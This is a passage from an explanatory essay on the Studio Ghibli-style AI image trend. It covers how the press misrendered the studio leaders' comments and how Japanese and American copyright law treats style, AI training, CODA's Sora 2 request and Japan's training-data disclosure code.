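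The French news agency AFP published an interview with Goro Miyazaki, the studio's managing director, on 2 April 2025. AFP had spoken to him days before OpenAI released the tool, so he wasn't responding to the pictures, though the interview was easy to mistake for a response. Goro said it wouldn't be surprising to see "a film made completely through AI" within two years, though he wasn't sure audiences would want to watch one. He also saw "great potential for unexpected talent to emerge" from new technology.

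As The Star prints the interview, Goro was answering a question about Ghibli's future. "It's not like they can be replaced," he said of the time when his father and Suzuki could no longer make films. He reasoned that younger people who grew up in peacetime couldn't create with the same approach as a generation that had known war. The article's headline called his father irreplaceable, which in that setting sounds like a comment on AI imitation, but Goro's reason would apply to a human successor as much as to a machine.

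Goro finally commented on the trend itself in August 2026, in a Bloomberg Businessweek feature by Sohee Kim and Felix Gillette. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Studio Ghibli’s Deepest Secret Is What Comes Next*, says the feature was mainly about who might one day lead the studio. "We didn't think much of it, to be honest," Goro said of the images. He added that it would become a problem if somebody began to earn "a lot of money" from them. In English, his first remark could mean that the studio had a low opinion of the images or that it paid them little attention. The remark about money makes the second meaning more likely.

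Goro also said, "We're not denying, or feeling negative, about AI technology itself." GamesRadar+'s headline, *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*, applies these words to the images, which makes the studio sound more approving than it was. Cartoon Brew's *Studio Ghibli On Its Next Film, AI, Miyazaki’s Successor* discusses the images and the technology separately and describes the studio as essentially agnostic about the technology.

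As an example of Ghibli's openness, Goro suggested that Isao Takahata, the studio's co-founder who died in 2018, would probably have been among the first to experiment with AI. Goro directed *From Up on Poppy Hill*, which GamesRadar+ wrongly credits to Takahata.

Goro didn't say how much money would count as a lot, or whether his condition applied to people selling Ghibli-style pictures or to the company that makes the tool. Asia Business Daily reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had about 4.5 million more paying subscribers than at the end of 2024. The Ghibli craze can't account for all of them, but it was the most visible use of ChatGPT in roughly the last week of that period. If subscription revenue counts, OpenAI may have passed Goro's threshold long before he described it. Ghibli also belongs to CODA, a trade body for Japanese rights holders that has made its own demand to OpenAI, so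 the studio's relaxed tone in interviews doesn't amount to permission.

Suzuki, the studio's chairman, was more dismissive. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, published an interview with him on 6 September 2026, according to 장 (2026), in *지브리풍 AI 그림, 의미도 없고 재미도 없다"…'日 원조'의 혹평*. Suzuki said he had turned down many interview requests at the height of the craze because he expected people to get bored of the images, and he thought they now had. Baseel (2026), in *Ghibli’s Toshio Suzuki not impressed by generative AI images*, agrees that the images attract less attention now but doubts that everyone has lost interest. GamesRadar+ was still calling them "increasingly popular" less than three weeks before the interview came out.

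Baseel's article credits the interview to another newspaper, the Mainichi Shimbun, although its link leads to the Asahi's website. Its translation also makes Suzuki sound ruder than other translations do, because it has him say that people with "a moderate amount of intelligence" can see through AI animation. Zotomayor's *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend* has "anyone with even a little knowledge", and the Korean and Chinese reports also refer to knowledge. Suzuki was apparently making the milder claim that people who know something about animation can spot the problems. He added that such work had little meaning and wasn't interesting.

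One prediction in the interview came from an AI system. The Asahi had asked it how Ghibli would develop in the age of AI, and it answered that the studio would become a cultural presence showing people what it means for humans to create. 三立娛樂星聞's *AI凸顯創作價值 吉卜力工作室：宮崎駿不知道AI是什麼* (2026) makes this sequence clear and includes Suzuki's amused reply that AI does think things through after all, but Baseel's article presents the prediction as Suzuki's own. Suzuki himself said that neither AI nor computer graphics could reproduce Miyazaki's way of expressing things.

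Suzuki also said that Miyazaki doesn't know what generative AI is. He contrasted AI, which gathers information from the internet to find the "optimal solution", with Miyazaki, who had cut himself off from outside information since starting work on *The Boy and the Heron*. Some readers of Zotomayor's article objected that the 2016 documentary proves otherwise. It shows that Miyazaki had seen a program teach a body to move, which is different from generating pictures on request. Still, Suzuki had heard Kawakami's team describe their drawing machine, and it would be odd if Miyazaki had never learned of the idea. Baseel suspects that Suzuki was exaggerating to convey that Miyazaki isn't interested, which seems the most likely explanation.

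## Whether copyright protects a style

Megumi Ishitani, the *One Piece* director, wanted legal action over the Ghibli-style images, but copyright gives the studio little basis for a claim when a picture shares only the look of its films. In both Japan and the United States, copyright covers particular drawings, characters and scenes, but not the general style in which they are drawn. Coverage of the trend often confused this with a separate question, whether OpenAI had infringed copyright by copying Ghibli's films to train its model. Whether the training was lawful does not determine whether a particular image infringes copyright, since even a lawfully trained model could produce a near copy of a film frame.

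### Three pictures under Japanese law

A Japanese court looks for similarity and dependence when deciding whether one picture infringes the copyright in another. Tatsuhiro Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* explains that similarity means people can directly perceive the earlier work's "essential expressive features" in the new one. A shared style isn't enough, because the law treats style as an idea rather than an expression. Dependence means that the new work was based on the earlier one, so someone who draws the same thing by coincidence hasn't infringed.

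A user might upload a photograph of her family on a beach and ask for it in the Ghibli style. The people, their poses and the beach come from her photograph, while the soft colours and rounded faces are style. Even if the model learned those features from Ghibli's films, the result does not resemble any particular Ghibli drawing, so it lacks the similarity required for infringement.

When someone uses ChatGPT to redraw another person's photograph in Ghibli's style, the photographer may have a better copyright claim than Ghibli does, because the new image can preserve much of what the photographer chose. PetaPixel's *Japan Considers Making AI-Generated Studio Ghibli Images Illegal* reproduces Ghibli-style versions of two famous photographs, "Afghan Girl" and the sailor kissing a nurse on V-J Day.

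Now suppose the user asks ChatGPT to put Totoro beside her children. Totoro is a specific design, with a round grey body, pointed ears and a pale belly with dark markings. If the picture reproduces that design, it is similar to Ghibli's drawings, and the user plainly depended on them because she asked for the character by name. A request for "a big friendly forest spirit" might produce a different creature, which would again share only an idea with the film. In a similar example from the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, a user who uploads a picture of a copyrighted character and gets back the same character in a slightly different pose has infringed.

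How someone uses a generated picture of Totoro also matters. A slide from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) lists generating an image for private viewing as an example of a use the Copyright Act allows. That allowance does not cover posting the image or selling prints of it, which a court would judge by the same standards as a hand-drawn picture.

A near copy of a frame from *Spirited Away*, such as the girl Chihiro sitting beside the masked spirit No-Face on a train, is the clearest case of infringement because it repeats the characters, composition and background. A user who asked for that scene obviously depended on the film. Even a user who had never seen the film and asked only for a girl on a train in the Ghibli style could be liable. As Ueno explains, government guidance from 2024 generally presumes dependence if the AI was trained on the work. The user can try to rebut this by showing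 that the system has technical safeguards that prevent it from reproducing its training material, but a near copy is strong evidence against this.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained on the films, which makes dependence harder to prove in this last case but makes little difference when users name the film or character themselves. According to Chambers, a rights holder can get an injunction whether or not the user was at fault, but can claim damages only if the user acted intentionally or negligently.

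The lawyer Masashi Nakano wrote in March 2026 that the Ghibli trend made it widely known in Japan that OpenAI holds users responsible for infringing pictures. Japanese law normally starts from the same position, but the company can still be liable. According to Chambers, a court may treat the provider as the infringer if its tool frequently produces infringing material, or if the provider knew that this was very likely and did nothing to discourage it. Technical safeguards count in the provider's favour. If infringing pictures are rare, the provider is unlikely to be liable even when a user deliberately copies something. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to block requests for Totoro or a particular frame, but much less reason to block requests for the Ghibli style.

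### The exchange in parliament

At a meeting of the Cabinet Committee of Japan's House of Representatives on 16 April 2025, opposition lawmaker Masato Imai asked how far "Ghiblification" was legal under the current interpretation of the law. Hirohiko Nakahara, a director-general at the education ministry, which oversees copyright policy, replied that this was ultimately for the courts to decide. He also confirmed the basic rule that a picture doesn't infringe copyright if it is similar only in style or ideas.

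Nakahara then said a picture might infringe only if it was "similar to or reliant on" an existing work, according to SoraNews24's English version of his remarks, which drew on a report in the Sankei Shimbun newspaper. PetaPixel printed the same words. The "or" misstates Japanese law. Keiko Momii, then head of the copyright division at the Agency for Cultural Affairs, told universities in 2023 that courts require both similarity and reliance. If reliance alone were enough, every Ghibli-style picture might infringe, since the model presumably learned the look from Ghibli's work or from copies of it.

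The mistake may have come from translation. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) slide uses 類似性や依拠性 for similarity and dependence. The particle や joins examples in an open-ended list and can be translated as "and" or "or", depending on context. If Nakahara used the same phrase, he was repeating the ordinary test.

Imai said that styles are free to use, but that a picture recognised as "Ghibli itself" would break the law. SoraNews24 thought this would be hard to prove because Ghibli has used 15 character designers. However, a court in a copyright case compares the picture with a particular work, such as a drawing of Totoro. The number of designers does not affect that comparison, though it would be a serious obstacle if the court had to define the studio's look.

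A lawmaker asked what the existing law meant, and an official explained it. PetaPixel's headline claimed that Japan was considering making the images illegal, but its article says that nobody had proposed legislation or filed a lawsuit.

### Training on the films in Japan

Copying a film into a training dataset counts as reproduction, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act removes that requirement when the purpose isn't to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work", or to let someone else enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example. Someone who watches *Spirited Away* enjoys it in this sense, but a company that extracts statistical patterns from its frames generally doesn't.

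Japan introduced a copyright exception for data analysis in 2009, before any other country, and revised it into its present form in 2018. It covers commercial companies and gives copyright owners no way to opt out. It doesn't require the company to have obtained its copies lawfully, although Chambers warns that knowingly collecting from pirate sites makes a developer more likely to be held liable later for infringing output.

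The article doesn't apply if the developer also has an "enjoyment" purpose, or if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". In March 2024 a subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on both exceptions, after receiving nearly 25,000 public comments. The guidance has no legal force, but it is the main official account of how the law applies to AI.

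Under the guidance on the first limit, a developer has an enjoyment purpose if it gives an existing model extra training so that the model will reproduce creative expression from the training material. Someone who tunes a model on Ghibli stills so that it will draw Totoro on request therefore can't rely on Article 30-4. Outputs that resemble the training material may be evidence of such a purpose if they appear "remarkably frequently", but occasional ones aren't enough. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University who sat on the subcommittee, says it added "remarkably" after he warned that the draft could force companies to prevent any frequent overlap.

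The panel disagreed more sharply over models tuned to imitate a creator's style without copying any particular work. In one of Ueno's examples, a company trains a model extensively on Ghibli's films, then produces huge numbers of pictures that share only the films' style but take business from the studio. The prevailing view was that this isn't unreasonable prejudice, because copyright never protected the studio from imitators of its style. Several members thought it could be, arguing that the "interests of the copyright owner" in Article 30-4 needn't be limited to the harm caused by infringing copies. The guidance's main text attributes their view to "a certain number" of members.

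Ueno agrees with the majority. He argues that losing business to pictures that copy nothing protected is not an injury to a copyright interest, and he worries that the minority view would discourage people from developing specialised models. He compares the case to software, where a programmer may study a rival's program and write a competing one using the same unprotected methods, even if the rival loses sales.

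Under the majority's reading, the exception still stops developers from copying, without paying, databases that their owners sell for data analysis. This answers a possible objection from the minority, that the exception would have little effect unless it was meant to prevent some harm beyond ordinary infringement. The majority's reading is therefore more persuasive, though no court has settled the point.

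Some summaries of the official position make the rule sound stricter than it is. AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, lists training on one creator's works among the uses that Article 30-4 doesn't cover, but only when the aim is to generate "the creative expressions of that creator". This phrase refers to recognisable parts of the works, not their shared style.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained its model unlawfully. GPT-4o is a general model, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI tuned it specifically on Ghibli's films. Japanese law might not govern the training. According to Chambers, claims for an injunction generally fall under the law of the place where the copying happened, and claims for damages fall under the law of the place where the harm occurred. If OpenAI copied the films in the United States, it would probably have to defend at least part of its conduct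 under American law.

Japanese courts may soon clarify the second limit. The Yomiuri Shimbun group has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its use of the group's articles, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei have jointly sued it over theirs. The cases were still pending in September 2026, and Chambers describes them as the first to test that limit directly. They concern news rather than drawings, so even a clear ruling might not settle how the limit applies when a model imitates a style.

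### American lawyers and fair use

American lawyers said much the same about style when the trend began. "Copyright law in the US does not protect ideas or styles," Chris Mammen, an intellectual property litigator, says in TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli craze a copyright timebomb?*. He noted that artists have imitated one another for centuries, but that AI has changed the speed, closeness and scale of imitation. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thought OpenAI's ban on living artists' styles was sensible because people dislike such imitation, not because it infringes copyright. OpenAI's distinction between artists and studios therefore doesn't come from copyright law.

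Josh Weigensberg, the lawyer who had asked whether OpenAI held a licence, told O'Brien and Parvini that the word "style" can be misleading because people sometimes use it for "specific, discernible, discrete elements of a work of art". He said you could freeze a frame of *Howl's Moving Castle* and find identical or substantially similar elements in an AI picture, so saying that copyright doesn't protect style is "not necessarily the end of the inquiry". His point applies to the Totoro picture and the copied frame, but it doesn't make the beach portrait infringing unless that picture contains equally specific elements.

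Weigensberg also thought that allowing Ghibli-style pictures might make sense if a company had licensed the films for training, but could be "problematic" without consent and payment. An AI company without a licence would probably argue fair use, a flexible American defence that Japan doesn't have. American courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

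Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to AI training in June 2025, in cases brought by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought that large numbers of competing works could defeat a fair-use defence even if none of them copied the originals. Alsup rejected that kind of argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors.

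Like the Japanese subcommittee, the two judges were divided over whether losing business to lawful imitations counts as harm under copyright law. On Chhabria's view, Ghibli might be able to challenge the training even though the pictures copied only its style. It would need evidence that the pictures had hurt its market, and Goro Miyazaki's relaxed remarks about the trend don't suggest that the studio has any. Neither ruling concerned pictures or binds other courts.

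Ghibli could also try claims other than copyright. Mammen told TechRadar that someone who presented an AI image as a real Ghibli product could face a claim for "false designation of origin" under trademark and unfair competition law. People usually understand a "Ghibli-style" caption to mean that Ghibli didn't make the image, so this claim would fit a seller of fake Ghibli posters much better than a parent sharing a family portrait. Mammen didn't suggest that OpenAI had misled anyone about an image's origin. Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court protected the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda's voice against an AI clone, but that it relied on publicity rights, which protect the commercial appeal of a person's identity.

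### The request over Sora 2

Japanese rights holders made their complaint formal seven months after the Ghibli craze, and it concerned video. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Copyright owners had to opt out to keep their work out of its videos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025).

On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA) sent OpenAI a written request. CODA (2025) said much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on such content. It asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission, and to respond "sincerely" to members' complaints about Sora 2's videos.

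CODA wrote its letter on behalf of 36 companies, including Studio Ghibli, according to GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*. "Demand" is too strong, because CODA made requests in the letter, as Gizmodo's *A Trade Group That Includes Studio Ghibli Just Slapped OpenAI* pointed out. CODA wrote at its members' request but didn't say which of them had asked, so the letter is weak evidence of what Ghibli wanted. The letter also didn't cover the still images from March.

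CODA objected to the opt-out system because Japanese law generally requires permission before someone uses a copyrighted work, and a later chance to object doesn't excuse infringement. This argument is strong for videos that show recognisable characters but weaker for training, because Article 30-4 allows much copying without permission. CODA argued that copying during training may infringe when a system reproduces specific works, as it said Sora 2 did. This is close to the 2024 guidance on enjoyment purposes, but CODA would need more evidence than a few lookalike videos.

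According to TechYes' *Coda studio ghibli sora 2 copyright infringement*, Sam Altman said in October that OpenAI would change the opt-out policy, and the Japanese government had also asked the company to stop replicating Japanese artwork. OpenAI has made no known public reply to CODA's letter. Changing the policy would address CODA's complaint about the videos, but not its request about training.

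### Disclosure of training data

Japan's government has since tried to help rights holders find out what AI companies trained on. On 25 August 2026 it adopted a code of principles that asks companies to publish an outline of their training data and methods, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The code isn't legally binding, and companies that accept it either follow each principle or explain why they don't. The draft covered foreign companies serving Japan and didn't force anyone to reveal trade secrets, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

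The code also asks companies to answer certain questions about individual works. A rights holder preparing a lawsuit, or a user whose picture looks suspiciously like an existing work, can ask whether the training data included material from particular web addresses or material identified in a similar way. Chambers notes that Japan has no equivalent of broad American discovery, which requires each side to hand over evidence, so these answers could help a rights holder decide whether to sue. For Ghibli, confirmation that a film was in the data would support the presumption of dependence. However, web addresses are more useful for tracing stills and fan drawings than complete films.

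Five companies, including Google and the Japanese company ABEJA, filed notices under the code on 26 October, the first day they could, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. Google and ABEJA both said they would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses. The government office that receives the notices doesn't review them, so a company can sign up to the code and still decline to tell a studio whether its work was in the training data.
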